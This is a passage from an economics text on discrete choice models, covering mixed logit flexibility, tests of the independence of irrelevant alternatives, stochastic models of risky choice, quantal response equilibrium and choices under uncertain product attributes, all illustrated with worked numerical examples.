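Adding the second bus leaves the odds between the car and the first bus unchanged within each group but changes them in the whole population. The second bus takes 28.7% of all trips, of which 21.3 percentage points come from the first bus and 7.5 from the car. Most passengers of the first bus belong to the group that likes buses, so they are more likely than car travelers to switch to the second bus.

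The car's share should still be 50%, because the buses are identical. Mixed logit gives 42.5% because each bus has its own independent error, and some people who would have driven take the second bus when its error happens to be high. This effect shrinks as differences in taste grow relative to the errors. If the two groups valued buses at +5 and −5, the car would keep 49.5%.

Mixed logit shares are averages over a distribution of weights, and with most distributions these averages have no simple formula. An analyst usually draws several hundred sets of weights at random, calculates the logit probabilities for each, and averages them. If there are only a few types of buyer, as in the bus example, the analyst can calculate the average exactly, and the model is called a latent class model.

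### How flexible is mixed logit?

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that for almost any random utility model and any tolerance, such as a tenth of a percentage point, some mixed logit matches the model's choice probabilities to within that tolerance in every choice set under consideration. Their theorem assumes that utility is a continuous function of the attributes and the buyer's tastes, that the alternatives are distinct, and that ties have zero probability.

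The proof approximates the true utilities with polynomials in the attributes, with coefficients that vary between buyers. It then adds Gumbel errors, so that each buyer's choice follows a logit model. If these errors are small enough, they hardly change anyone's choice. Making them small is the same as giving each buyer a very large scale, so a mixed logit can also approximate a population of buyers who maximise utility exactly and differ only in taste.

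The theorem doesn't specify which distribution of weights to use or how many polynomial terms to include. McFadden and Train point out that it also doesn't guarantee that the data can identify the weights. The theorem excludes exact duplicates, because a buyer who doesn't care about colour is always tied between the red and blue buses. It also excludes buyers whose choices no random utility model can describe, such as those who become more likely to buy a product when a worse version of it appears.

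Analysts often leave out the extra polynomial terms and use only the original attributes, which can be a serious restriction. Suppose V depends only on quality, with a weight that varies between buyers, plus a constant for each product that is the same for all buyers. A, B and C have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so B is halfway between the other two. Leaving the errors aside, a high constant for B lets some buyers rank it first but none rank it last, and a low constant does the opposite. No choice of constants and weights lets some buyers rank B first while others rank it last.

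*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022) shows that a mixed logit generally needs at least n − 1 attributes to approximate every random utility model over n alternatives. Three products need two attributes, so V has enough for A, B and C if it includes cheapness as well as quality. Five attributes are too few for fifty products, unless V also includes terms such as price squared or price multiplied by quality.

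They illustrated the problem with data on four fishing sites, each described by a price and a measure of quality. Approximating every preference ranking of four sites requires three attributes, and with only two, the model could not closely approximate half of the possible rankings. For some of these, even the closest mixed logit gave choice probabilities that were wrong by more than 70 percentage points. Substitution was also limited. When one site closed, no choice of weights could make another site's share rise by more than 12 percentage points. These are worst cases, in which everyone has the same ranking and the model approximates it badly. The errors should be smaller in a population with mixed preferences, but the limits on substitution are a concern for anyone using the model to predict the effect of withdrawing a product.

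### Testing for constant odds

The usual test of constant odds is the Hausman-McFadden test, proposed in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1984). The analyst estimates the weights from all the data, then drops one option and everyone who chose it, and estimates the weights again. If the odds are constant, the two sets of estimates should differ only by sampling error.

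Suppose the full data give a quality weight of 3.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and the data without C give 3.8 with a standard error of 0.7. The test statistic is the squared difference between the weights, divided by the difference between their squared standard errors:

(3.8 − 3.0)² / (0.7² − 0.5²) = 0.64 / 0.24 = 2.67.

The statistic is below 3.84, the critical value at the 5% level, so this test does not reject constant odds. With several weights, the same calculation is done with matrices. McFadden and Hausman also proposed fitting a nested logit and testing whether λ is 1, but this requires the analyst to guess the right nests.

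The statistic should always be positive, but it is often negative. If the second standard error in the example had been 0.48, the denominator would have been negative. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, reviewed 276 studies that used the test between 1984 and early 2010 and found that 16.2% of the reported values were negative. Most researchers took a negative value as support for constant odds, as McFadden and Hausman had suggested.

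Vijverberg traces the problem to the second standard error. The usual calculation treats the people who chose one of the remaining options as a fixed group, although a new sample would put different people in it. Calculating both standard errors from the full-data weights corrects this and guarantees a positive statistic. The correction matters even when the usual statistic is positive. Vijverberg simulated data that violated constant odds and compared the two tests. Among samples of 1,000 observations that the corrected test flagged at the 5% level, the usual test, adjusted for its false alarm rate, detected the violation in only about 11%. With 7,500 observations, the figure was 21%. Many of the 276 studies may therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about constant odds.

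*New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) proposes a test based on pairs of products. If the logit model is right, choices among people who bought either A or B follow a two-product logit, as do choices among people who bought either B or C. The test checks whether all the pairs are consistent with the same weights, so the analyst does not have to choose which option to drop. Fok and Paap compared it with the Hausman-McFadden test on simulated choices among four options, using a 5% significance level. The detection rates below adjust for each test's false alarms.

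| | 400 choices | 1,000 choices | 4,000 choices | 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, Hausman-McFadden | 15% | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| False alarms, pairs | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Nested logit detected, Hausman-McFadden | 10% | 25% | 69% | 81% |
| Nested logit detected, pairs | 64% | 80% | 94% | 97% |
| Mixed logit detected, Hausman-McFadden | 5% | 7% | 24% | 49% |
| Mixed logit detected, pairs | 8% | 16% | 45% | 66% |

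With 400 choices, the Hausman-McFadden test detected the mixed logit 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The pairs test did better but still missed most of the mixed logits in samples of 4,000 or fewer. An analyst who finds no violation in a small survey has therefore learned very little about whether the odds are constant. In *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, Cheng and Long (2007) had already concluded from their own simulations that tests based on dropping options are "unsatisfactory for applied work".

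Market shares provide another test of constant odds. In the logit model, if the outside option's V is 0, the logarithm of the ratio of a product's share to the outside option's share equals the product's V, which depends on the product's own price and attributes and not on how closely its rivals resemble it. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) adds measures of that resemblance to the equation and finds that they strongly predict market shares, which is clear evidence against constant odds in those data.

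Testing for every possible violation is much harder than testing for a particular one. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, proved that a test able to detect any violation in any choice set needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of products. Their lower bound on the sample size roughly doubles with every two extra products. For choices between pairs alone, the bound grows in proportion to the number of products.

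A shop usually has a narrower question, such as whether a second label for A would take customers from B. It could test this by adding the label in only some branches. B's share should be 26.2% in those branches and 36.9% in the others if the odds are constant, but 36.9% in both groups if buyers ignore the copy. With 500 purchases in each group, the difference between the two shares would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to tell these predictions apart.

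## Choosing between risky products

The buyers of A, B and C knew exactly what they would get. When buyers are unsure, an analyst can use each product's expected utility as its V. The refurbished laptop, with its 80% chance of working, then has a V of 8, and the slower new laptop has a V of 7. With a scale of 1, the logit formula predicts that buyers choose the refurbished laptop 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 73.1% of the time.

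This is only one way to add randomness to expected utility, and the alternatives can make very different predictions about the same buyer.

### Random errors, random tastes and slips

In the logit model of risky choice, the buyer has one fixed set of tastes, and a random error is added to the expected utility of each product.

In a random-preference model, the tastes themselves vary. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, describes a person who draws a utility function from an urn for each choice, follows it exactly and puts it back. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed this approach for risky choices in 1995, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave it an axiomatic foundation in 2006. Suppose a working refurbished laptop is always worth 10, but the value of the slower laptop is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 9. The buyer chooses the slower one when its value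 is above 8, which happens 25% of the time.

A slip model assumes that the buyer has fixed tastes and maximises expected utility except during occasional lapses. Suppose the refurbished laptop has the higher expected utility. If the buyer lapses 10% of the time and then picks either laptop at random, they choose the refurbished one 95% of the time.

These models differ most clearly when one option is better in every respect. Suppose another shop sells the same refurbished laptop at the same price, but with only a 70% chance of working. This second refurbished laptop has an expected utility of 7, the same as the slower new laptop.

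| Model | Chooses the 80% laptop over the slower new one | Chooses the 80% laptop over the 70% one |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 73% | 73% |
| Random preferences | 75% | 100% |
| Slips | 95% | 95% |

The logit model predicts the same choice probabilities for a difficult trade-off as for a choice with one obviously worse option, because the gap in expected utility is 1 in both cases. But real people rarely choose an option that is worse in every respect, and Wilcox notes that models of this kind are poor at predicting how rarely they do.

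The random-preference model has the opposite problem, because it rules out even a single purchase of the worse laptop. Nobody who wants a working laptop prefers a 70% chance of getting one to an 80% chance. Analysts usually allow for such purchases by adding a small probability of slips. Slips alone cannot explain the variation in people's choices, since they are equally likely in easy and hard choices, and the repeated-choice experiments found reversals mostly in hard ones.

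### When more cautious buyers take more risk

The logit model can also get the effect of risk aversion backwards. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) illustrates this with two gambles. Gamble x pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. Gamble y pays $5 for sure.

They use a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion, in which the utility of an amount m is

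u(m) = m^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

or ln(m) if r is 1. A buyer with an r of 0 cares only about the average payment, and a higher r means more aversion to risk. "Constant relative" means that multiplying every prize by the same number never changes which gamble the buyer prefers.

If r is 2, for example, u(m) is −1/m. The expected utility of x is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1/60) = −0.902, and the utility of y is −0.2. The logit probability of choosing x is 1 / (1 + exp(0.702)), or 33%.

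| Risk aversion r | Expected utility of x | Utility of y | Logit probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.90 | 5.00 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 3.35 | 4.47 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 4.71 | 5.98 | 22% |
| 2 | −0.902 | −0.200 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.225 | −0.0004 | 44% |

A buyer who maximises expected utility exactly chooses the riskier gamble x if their risk aversion r is below about 0.185, and y if it is above. In the logit model, the probability of choosing x falls as r rises to 0.75 but then increases, so beyond 0.75 more cautious buyers are predicted to choose the riskier gamble more often.

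Buyers with a higher r value x less. The certainty equivalent of x, the sure payment they regard as equally good, falls from $1.93 at an r of 0.75 to $1.03 at an r of 5. The gap in expected utility nevertheless shrinks from 1.27 to 0.22, because the differences in u between the prizes get smaller as r grows. The difference in utility between $1 and $5, for example, is 4 at an r of 0 but only 0.25 at an r of 5.

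In expected-utility theory, the size of the utilities has no meaning, because doubling them all leaves every preference between gambles the same. In the logit formula, however, doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling the scale. An analyst who raises r and keeps the scale at 1 therefore makes the buyer more cautious and also makes the errors larger relative to the differences in utility.

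The choice probabilities depend even on the currency unit. Counting the prizes in cents instead of dollars multiplies every utility by 100^(1 − r). At r = 0.5, this factor is 10, and the probability of choosing x falls from 25% to about 1 in 75,000. At r = 2, the factor is 0.01, and the probability rises from 33% to 49.8%. The turning point falls from 0.75 to about 0.34. Making the prizes 100 times as large would have the same effect. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as prizes grow, the turning point approaches the r at which the buyer is indifferent, here 0.185.

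They prove that the same problem arises for every pair of gambles where less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. The proof holds for any errors that are independent and share a continuous distribution, so assuming normal errors doesn't avoid the problem. It also holds for the other common utility function, with constant absolute risk aversion, in which adding the same amount to every prize never changes preferences.

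Random preferences avoid the problem because each draw of r is followed exactly. The buyer takes x whenever the draw is below 0.185, and the size of the gap in utility is irrelevant. If a buyer's typical r rises, the whole distribution of draws moves up and fewer of them fall below 0.185. With logistic draws and a scale of 2.5, the probability of x is

1 / [1 + exp(2.5 × (r − 0.185))],

which is 61% for a typical r of 0, 20% for 0.75 and 1% for 2.

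### Should the probability always fall?

Random preferences pass a demanding test, which requires the probability of choosing the riskier gamble to fall whenever higher risk aversion can only move people away from it. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think this test is too strict.

One gamble pays $4, $9 or $12 with equal probability, and a safer one pays $4 with probability 1/3 and $10 otherwise. Buyers with an r above 4.91 prefer the safer gamble. Keffert and Schweizer find that this preference is strongest at an r of 6. Extremely cautious buyers are nearly indifferent, because they care almost only about the worst outcome, which is $4 in both gambles. At an r of 20, a buyer would accept the riskier gamble if paid less than a thousandth of a cent extra. Yet a random-preference model with a typical r of 20 predicts that the buyer will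 nearly always pick the safer one. That probability seems too high if people make mistakes when two options are almost equally good.

They propose a weaker test based on strength of preference, measured as the payment that would make the less attractive gamble as good as the other. The probability of choosing the safer gamble must rise with risk aversion only if the strength of preference for it also rises. Under this test, failures on the gambles with a $4 minimum don't count against a model. The logit of expected utility still fails, because the strength of preference for a sure amount, like the $5 from y, over a gamble always rises with risk aversion.

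### Putting the difference on a meaningful scale

The repairs keep the logit formula but replace the difference in expected utility with something that has fixed units.

Certainty equivalents can be used as V. At an r of 2, x is worth $1.11 to the buyer and y $5, so V differs by 3.89. This works whenever one option is a sure amount, but it can fail when both are risky. Keffert and Schweizer consider a choice between an equal chance of 4,500 or 50 and an equal chance of 2,500 or 1,000. As r rises, the probability of choosing the safer gamble starts to fall at 1.67. Apesteguia and Ballester calculate that with expected utilities it starts to fall at 0.49.

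Keffert and Schweizer's own solution is to use the compensating payment itself. At an r of 2, a buyer would need an extra $3.54 on both prizes of x to find it as good as y, so the logit formula uses a difference of 3.54. With two options, this always passes their weaker test. With three or more, V is minus the payment that would make each option as good as the best one, and it can rank the options differently from the buyer. Suppose the options are $4 for sure, an equal chance of $2 or $3, and an equal chance of $1 or $10. A buyer with an r of 2 likes the $1 or $10 gamble least, but an extra $1.42 on both its prizes would make it as good as the sure $4, while the $2 or $3 gamble would need $1.56. The model therefore gives the worst option a higher probability than the second best.

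Wilcox's fix, called contextual utility, divides the difference in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes on offer. The idea comes partly from experiments on perception, in which people confuse two tones more often when they hear them among a wider range of tones.

The method is simple for x and y. Measure utility so that $1 is worth 0 and $60 is worth 1. Then x is worth 0.1 whatever the buyer's risk aversion, because it has a 0.1 chance of the top prize. The value of y is

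[u(5) − u(1)] / [u(60) − u(1)],

which is 0.07 at an r of 0, 0.28 at 0.75, 0.81 at 2 and nearly 1 at 5. A theorem published by John Pratt in 1964 guarantees that this ratio rises with risk aversion, so the probability of choosing x must fall.

| Probability of x when r is | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of expected utility, scale 1 | 87% | 25% | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Logit of certainty equivalents, scale 1 | 87% | 10% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
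| Logit of compensating payments, scale 1 | 87% | 17% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Contextual utility, scale 5 | 54% | 40% | 29% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Random preferences, scale 2.5 | 61% | 31% | 20% | 1.1% | Almost 0 |

The scales in the table are in different units, so only the direction of change in each row is comparable.

Wilcox proves that, under contextual utility, more risk-averse buyers are more likely to choose the safer of two gambles with the same average payment when there are at most three different prizes. With more prizes, this can fail. Keffert and Schweizer give the example of an equal chance of 2, 3, 8 or 10 against an equal chance of 4 or 7. With a scale of 5, the probability of choosing the safer gamble rises to 79.2% at an r of about 5.5 and then falls towards 77.7%. This failure is much milder than the one for x and y.

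The dependence on extreme prizes seems more troubling. Suppose x and y each come with the same extra one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. For a buyer with an r of 0, this adds about $1 to the value of each. But it widens the range of prizes from $59 to almost $1 million, so contextual utility predicts that the buyer will choose almost at random.

Contextual utility also implies that higher stakes don't make people's choices less error-prone if their relative risk aversion is constant. Multiplying every prize by 100 multiplies the difference in expected utility and the range of utilities by the same factor, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Wilcox concludes that experimenters who want stronger incentives may do better to narrow the range of prizes than to raise them all. For shoppers, this would mean that choosing between risky cars is as error-prone as choosing between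 risky toasters, provided the prices and possible losses are in proportion.

### How much does it distort estimates?

Apesteguia and Ballester compared the logit of expected utility with random preferences, using choices between pairs of gambles that Steffen Andersen and colleagues had collected from 253 Danish adults. The estimated r was 0.66 with the logit model and 0.75 with random preferences. Among the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. These figures come from the 2015 draft of the article, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018. A reply to the article that year used estimates of 0.661 and 0.752, so the main result did not change.

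Apesteguia and Ballester attribute the lower figure to a bias in the logit model. With a fixed scale, the model represents very cautious people poorly, because raising r beyond the turning point makes safe choices less likely. The turning point was below 0.66 for 22 of the 36 pairs of gambles that involved a real trade-off.

In their reply, *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, Conte and Hey (2018) point out that nobody knows the subjects' true risk aversion, so a lower estimate is not necessarily biased. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers to the same questions from each model, then fitted both models to every set.

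| | Logit estimate of r | Random-preference estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated logit subjects, true r 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Simulated random-preference subjects, typical r 0.752 | 0.676 | 0.752 |
| Real subjects | 0.661 | 0.752 |

Each model recovers the true r from data simulated with that model, so an analyst can still estimate r despite the turning point. But the results for the real subjects look more like the second row than the first. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.015 across simulations, so a random-preference estimate of 0.752 would be surprising if the logit model were right. This is only weak support for random preferences, because both models assume that all 253 people have the same tastes.

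Conte and Hey also explain why several choices can identify r when one cannot. If someone picks y over x, the analyst learns only that r is probably above 0.185. If the chance of the $60 prize rises to 0.3, the value of r at which a buyer is indifferent rises to 0.801. Someone who picks the sure $5 in the original choice but the gamble in the new one probably has an r between these two values, whichever model the analyst uses.

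The gap in expected utility shrinks as r rises, but only because of the units in the formula for u. A different formula with exactly the same preferences could make the gap grow. The shrinking gap is therefore less convincing as evidence that the logit model captures a real feature of preferences.

The units matter less if the analyst estimates the scale along with r. A very cautious person's high r shrinks the utilities, but a high scale can cancel this. Wilcox found this pattern in data from Hey's experiment, in which 53 people made 500 choices each. When Wilcox estimated r and the scale separately for each person, the logarithm of the scale rose almost linearly with r. An r higher by 1 went with a scale about 70 times as large. It seems unlikely that slightly more cautious people are that much more precise, so the scale was probably correcting for the units.

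Keffert and Schweizer tested how much the scale matters by estimating a separate r for each of the 253 Danish subjects. They used five models: the logit of expected utility, the logit of certainty equivalents, the logit of compensating payments, contextual utility and random preferences. They fitted each model twice, first with a separate scale and slip rate for each subject and then with the same ones for everyone.

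Using a common scale instead of individual scales greatly changed the estimates of r from the logit of expected utility. With a common scale, all these estimates were between −1 and 1, and for 164 people they differed by more than 0.2 from the estimates with individual scales. For each of the other four models, the two estimates were within 0.2 of each other for at least 199 people. With individual scales, all five models gave similar estimates, at least in the range that the questions could measure, and none fitted clearly better than the rest.

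The logit of certainty equivalents had a subtler problem, because its likelihood could be highest at the wrong value of r. One subject's answers implied an r above 1.16 in three sets of questions and between 0.15 and 0.65 in the fourth. Estimates based on random preferences and on compensating payments were near 1 for this person. The certainty-equivalent logit's likelihood had two peaks, and the higher one gave an estimate of 3.23.

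Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, similarly show that the estimate of r is not distorted if one scale applies to all the questions and is estimated jointly with r. The estimate can be distorted when the analyst assumes a common scale for sets of questions whose effective scales differ, but letting the scale vary between sets removes the distortion. The original criticism therefore applies to the common practice of modelling people with different levels of risk aversion but the same scale, and does not justify abandoning random utility models.

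When random preferences involve a single random taste, the analyst only has to find the value of r at which the buyer is indifferent. With several random tastes, the analyst has to find every combination that makes the buyer indifferent and calculate the probability that the buyer's tastes fall on either side, which Conte and Hey say is often hard.

### Is expected utility plus noise enough?

Orme and Hey asked each subject the same 100 questions twice. They concluded that expected utility plus noise describes behaviour reasonably well, and suggested that economists study the noise instead of inventing more alternatives to expected utility. Some apparent violations of expected utility disappear once a model includes noise.

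Suppose a buyer can choose the refurbished laptop, the slower new one, or a coin toss between them. The coin toss has an expected utility of 7.5, so it is never the best option for an exact maximiser. The logit formula still gives it 30.7% of choices. An experimenter who ignored noise might conclude that these buyers prefer to leave the choice to chance. A random preference model does not produce this result, because every draw of preferences makes one of the laptops at least as good as the coin toss. Wilcox traces this point to work by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Marschak in 1963.

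Noise can also look like the common ratio effect, a well-known violation of expected utility. If the laptops are prizes in a raffle with a one in four chance of winning, their expected utilities fall from 8 and 7 to 2 and 1.75. The ranking is the same, but the gap is a quarter as large, so the logit probability of choosing the refurbished laptop falls from 73% to 56%. With random preferences or slips, that probability would not change.

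But the observed effect is too large for noise alone to explain. In a hypothetical question that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances of winning were a quarter as large, only 35% preferred a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000.

The random-preference and slip models both predict that the figure stays at 80%. For the logit model, 80% implies a gap in expected utility of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at a scale of 1. A quarter of that gap, 0.35, gives 58.6%. Allowing people to differ in tastes and scales can lower the prediction to about 56%, but no further. None of the models can explain why most people switched to the larger prize.

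Rank-dependent utility can. In this theory, people weigh outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities. For a gamble that pays one prize or nothing, the utility of the prize is multiplied by w(p) instead of p, where p is the chance of winning. One common form is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

If γ is 0.65, an 80% chance counts as 0.686, a 25% chance as 0.290 and a 20% chance as 0.256. Suppose 4,000 has a utility of 1 and 3,000 has a utility of 0.8. The sure 3,000 then has a higher value (0.8) than the 80% chance of 4,000 (0.686), but the 20% chance of 4,000 has a higher value (0.256) than the 25% chance of 3,000 (0.232). A logit model can use these values in place of expected utilities, so a better theory of risk can be combined with a model of noise.

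Wilcox measured how much probability weights and contextual utility each contribute, using Orme and Hey's data from 80 subjects. Each gamble used three of the four prizes £0, £10, £20 and £30. Over the 12,000 choices used for estimation, adding probability weights to contextual utility made the average choice about 0.9% more probable under the model. Replacing the ordinary logit with contextual utility, while keeping expected utility, made it only about 0.4% more probable.

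Probability weights helped less with prediction. Wilcox estimated the models from gambles that included a prize of £0, where people mostly made the safer choice, and used them to predict 4,000 choices between gambles over £10, £20 and £30, where people mostly made the riskier one. Adding probability weights improved the average prediction by only about 0.5%. Switching from the ordinary logit to contextual utility, with probability weights in both, improved it by about 2.9%. In these data at least, Hey's advice to study the noise was good for predicting choices with new prizes. But an average over ordinary gambles can hide large errors in particular ones, as Kahneman and Tversky's questions show.

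### When the risk is what someone else will do

The seller of a refurbished laptop may decide whether to send a faulty one. The chance of a fault then depends on how likely the seller thinks the buyer is to check, so it is no longer fixed at 20%. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium for such situations in 1995. Each player makes a logit choice based on expected utilities, which are calculated from the other players' actual logit probabilities.

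Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| | Seller sends a sound laptop | Seller sends a faulty laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer inspects it | Buyer 3, seller 2 | Buyer 2, seller 0 |
| Buyer does not inspect it | Buyer 4, seller 2 | Buyer 0, seller 4 |

Let p be the probability that the buyer inspects and q the probability that the laptop is faulty. Inspecting has an expected utility of 3 − q for the buyer, and not inspecting has 4 − 4q, so the advantage of inspecting is 3q − 1. For the seller, the advantage of sending a faulty laptop is 4(1 − p) − 2 = 2 − 4p. With a scale of 1, the two logit formulas are

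p = 1 / [1 + exp(1 − 3q)]

q = 1 / [1 + exp(4p − 2)].

Both conditions hold only when p is 57.1% and q is 42.9%. If both players maximised exactly, each would have to be indifferent between their options, because a predictable buyer or seller would be easy to exploit. This gives the Nash equilibrium, where p is 50% and q is 33.3%. Raising the scale to 10 brings the logit probabilities close to these values, at 51.7% and 33.6%.

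The models differ on what happens if a faulty laptop becomes more harmful to a buyer who does not inspect it. Suppose the buyer's utility in that case falls from 0 to −3. In the Nash equilibrium, the buyer still inspects 50% of the time, because that rate keeps the seller indifferent, and only the seller's behaviour changes. In the quantal response equilibrium with a scale of 1, the buyer's inspection rate rises from 57.1% to 70.1%, and the share of faulty laptops falls to 30.9%. The quantal response prediction is easier to believe, because buyers take more care when they have more to lose.

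Apesteguia and Ballester point out that quantal response equilibrium has the same problem with risk aversion. If the payoffs are in money and the analyst calculates utilities with a high r and a fixed scale, a more cautious player may be more likely to take the riskier action than a less cautious player with the same beliefs about the others.

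## Products with uncertain attributes

A refurbished laptop either works or doesn't, but with most products buyers are uncertain about smaller differences in quality. A buyer may know exactly what product A costs but have only a rough idea of its quality from reviews or an earlier purchase. Decision theorists describe the buyer's beliefs as a probability distribution over possible levels of quality. For now, we assume the buyer cannot learn more before choosing.

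### When averages are enough

Suppose A's quality is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. With weights of 3 and 2, A's utility is either 3.0 or 3.6. Its expected utility is 3.3, the same as when its quality was certain to be 0.9.

This works because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

E[w_1 × x_1 + w_2 × x_2 + …] = w_1 × E[x_1] + w_2 × E[x_2] + …

where E means the average over the buyer's beliefs. The spread of possible qualities makes no difference. A logit model with a weighted sum as its V therefore already contains an expected-utility buyer, as long as the analyst enters the attribute levels that buyers expect. This buyer is risk neutral, meaning that an uncertain value is as good as a certain one with the same average.

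The result holds only if V is linear in the attributes. Suppose V includes the logarithm of price with a weight of −2, and hidden fees make a product's final price equally likely to be $5 or $15. This uncertain price has the same expected V as a certain price of $8.66, so it ranks above a certain price of $10, the average of the two. An analyst who chose logarithms because they fit sales data well has also assumed, perhaps without noticing, that buyers prefer an uncertain price to a certain one with the same average.

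A weaker condition allows utility to be curved in each attribute. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, call attributes additively independent if preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, and not on how the attributes vary together. Expected utility is a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute, if and only if this condition holds.

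Additive independence is a demanding condition, as a choice between two mystery boxes shows. The first box contains A or C with equal probability, so the buyer gets either high quality at a high price or low quality at a low price. The second is equally likely to contain a product that scores 0.9 on both quality and cheapness or one that scores 0.3 on both. In each box, each attribute is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, so additive independence requires the buyer to be indifferent between the boxes. Both have an expected utility of 3.0 with our weights. But the first box gives a utility of 2.7 or 3.3, while the second gives 1.5 or 4.5, so a cautious buyer would prefer the first.

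A buyer who is not risk neutral might still trade quality against price at a constant rate when both are known. Choices between known products can therefore be evidence that the buyer values them by a weighted sum of quality and price, but we can't infer from those choices whether the buyer is risk neutral.

### Subtracting a penalty for risk

Roberts and Urban, in *New Consumer Durable Brand Choice*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1988, kept the weighted sum and added risk aversion. They let X be a product's total value and gave it a utility of

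−exp(−r × X)

where a larger r means more aversion to risk. Their reason for choosing this formula is that X is supposed to measure strength of preference, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 3 to 4. David Bell and Raiffa had argued that a buyer's attitude to gambles over such a measure should be the same at every level, and only linear and exponential utility functions have this property. There was little evidence to decide between the two, but Roberts and Urban cite a study of 43 students judging job offers in which the exponential fitted better for 40 of them.

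They also assumed that beliefs about X follow a normal distribution, with mean m and variance v. To find expected utility, we multiply exp(−rx) by the normal density and integrate. The exponent in this product is

−rx − (x − m)² / 2v,

which we can rearrange as

−(x − m + rv)² / 2v − rm + r²v/2.

The first term belongs to another normal density, centred on m − rv, and a density integrates to 1. This leaves

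E[exp(−rX)] = exp(−rm + r²v/2).

A certain value of c would give exp(−rc). Setting the two equal gives the certainty equivalent:

c = m − r × v / 2.

The buyer subtracts a penalty from a product's average value in proportion to the variance of that value. Suppose A's value has a variance of 1, the values of the other two products are certain, and r is 0.6. The penalty for A is then 0.6 × 1 / 2 = 0.3.

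| Product | Average value | Certainty equivalent | Logit share without the penalty | Logit share with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 3.0 | 40.8% | 33.8% |
| B | 3.2 | 3.2 | 36.9% | 41.2% |
| C | 2.7 | 2.7 | 22.4% | 25.0% |

A buyer who always maximises expected utility switches completely from A to B, while in the logit model A loses about a sixth of its sales. Each extra dollar of price lowers V by 0.2, so A's seller could recover those sales by cutting the price by $1.50, which raises V by 0.3, or by offering a guarantee that removes the uncertainty.

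Using certainty equivalents as V also avoids the reversal in which more cautious buyers take more risk. The penalty grows steadily with r, so A's odds against any less variable product always fall as r rises. The normal distribution is only an approximation, though. If all of A's uncertainty comes from its quality, a variance of 1 means a standard deviation of a third of the quality scale, and the distribution would give a good deal of probability to qualities above the maximum of 1.

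Roberts and Urban split the variance into two parts. One part comes from uncertainty about a car model's average quality, and information can reduce it. The other comes from differences between individual cars of that model, so a buyer who knows the average quality perfectly can still get a bad car.

In March 1983 Roberts and Urban tried the model on a luxury car that its manufacturer had redesigned for 1985. They interviewed 336 people, a third of whom drove the existing version while the rest drove a prototype of the new one. Everyone then watched a video in which actors playing owners either praised or criticised the car. Roberts and Urban related people's stated chances of buying each car to its price, how much they liked it and how risky it seemed. The weight on risk was negative and statistically significant before the drive, after the drive and after the video.

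Perceived risk also rose substantially after the negative video, which the theory does not predict. If beliefs are normally distributed and the buyer knows how much individual cars vary, any news, good or bad, makes the buyer more certain. The rise probably reflects how Roberts and Urban measured risk. They asked people how unreliable the car seemed, and a person who is quite sure that a car is bad will also call it unreliable. A weight on such a measure may include a dislike of poor quality as well as a dislike of uncertainty.

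### How information changes sales

Better information changes how much a product sells, even if buyers' expectations were right on average. Suppose a product is equally likely to be better than its only rival by 3 or worse by 1. Buyers who cannot tell which is true expect it to be better by 1, and choose it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 73%.

Buyers who know the uncertain attribute choose the product 95% of the time if it is better than the alternative and 27% of the time if it is worse. If both cases are equally likely, the average is 61%, compared with 73% among buyers who don't know the attribute. The average is lower because good news adds only 22 percentage points while bad news takes away 46, as the logistic curve flattens out near 100%. Among buyers who always maximise expected utility, learning the attribute would reduce the product's share from 100% to 50%.

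Information would help the product if buyers initially expected it to be worse than the alternative. For example, if its utility were equally likely to be 3 lower or 1 higher than the alternative's, telling buyers which was true would raise its average share from 27% to 39%.

In the first case, information benefits buyers but reduces the product's sales. Buyers' average utility, measured relative to the rival's V, rises from 1.31 to 1.68 if the random part of utility is taste, and from 0.73 to 1.29 if it is error. A seller with a popular product may therefore prefer to withhold this information.

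An analyst who knows more than the buyers can badly misread their choices. Suppose the analyst has tested many such products and knows which are good, but the buyers don't. The buyers choose good and bad ones equally often, 73% of the time, so the estimated weight on quality will be zero. The analyst might conclude that buyers do not care about quality, when they care a lot but cannot tell which products are good.

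### Learning from purchases and advertising

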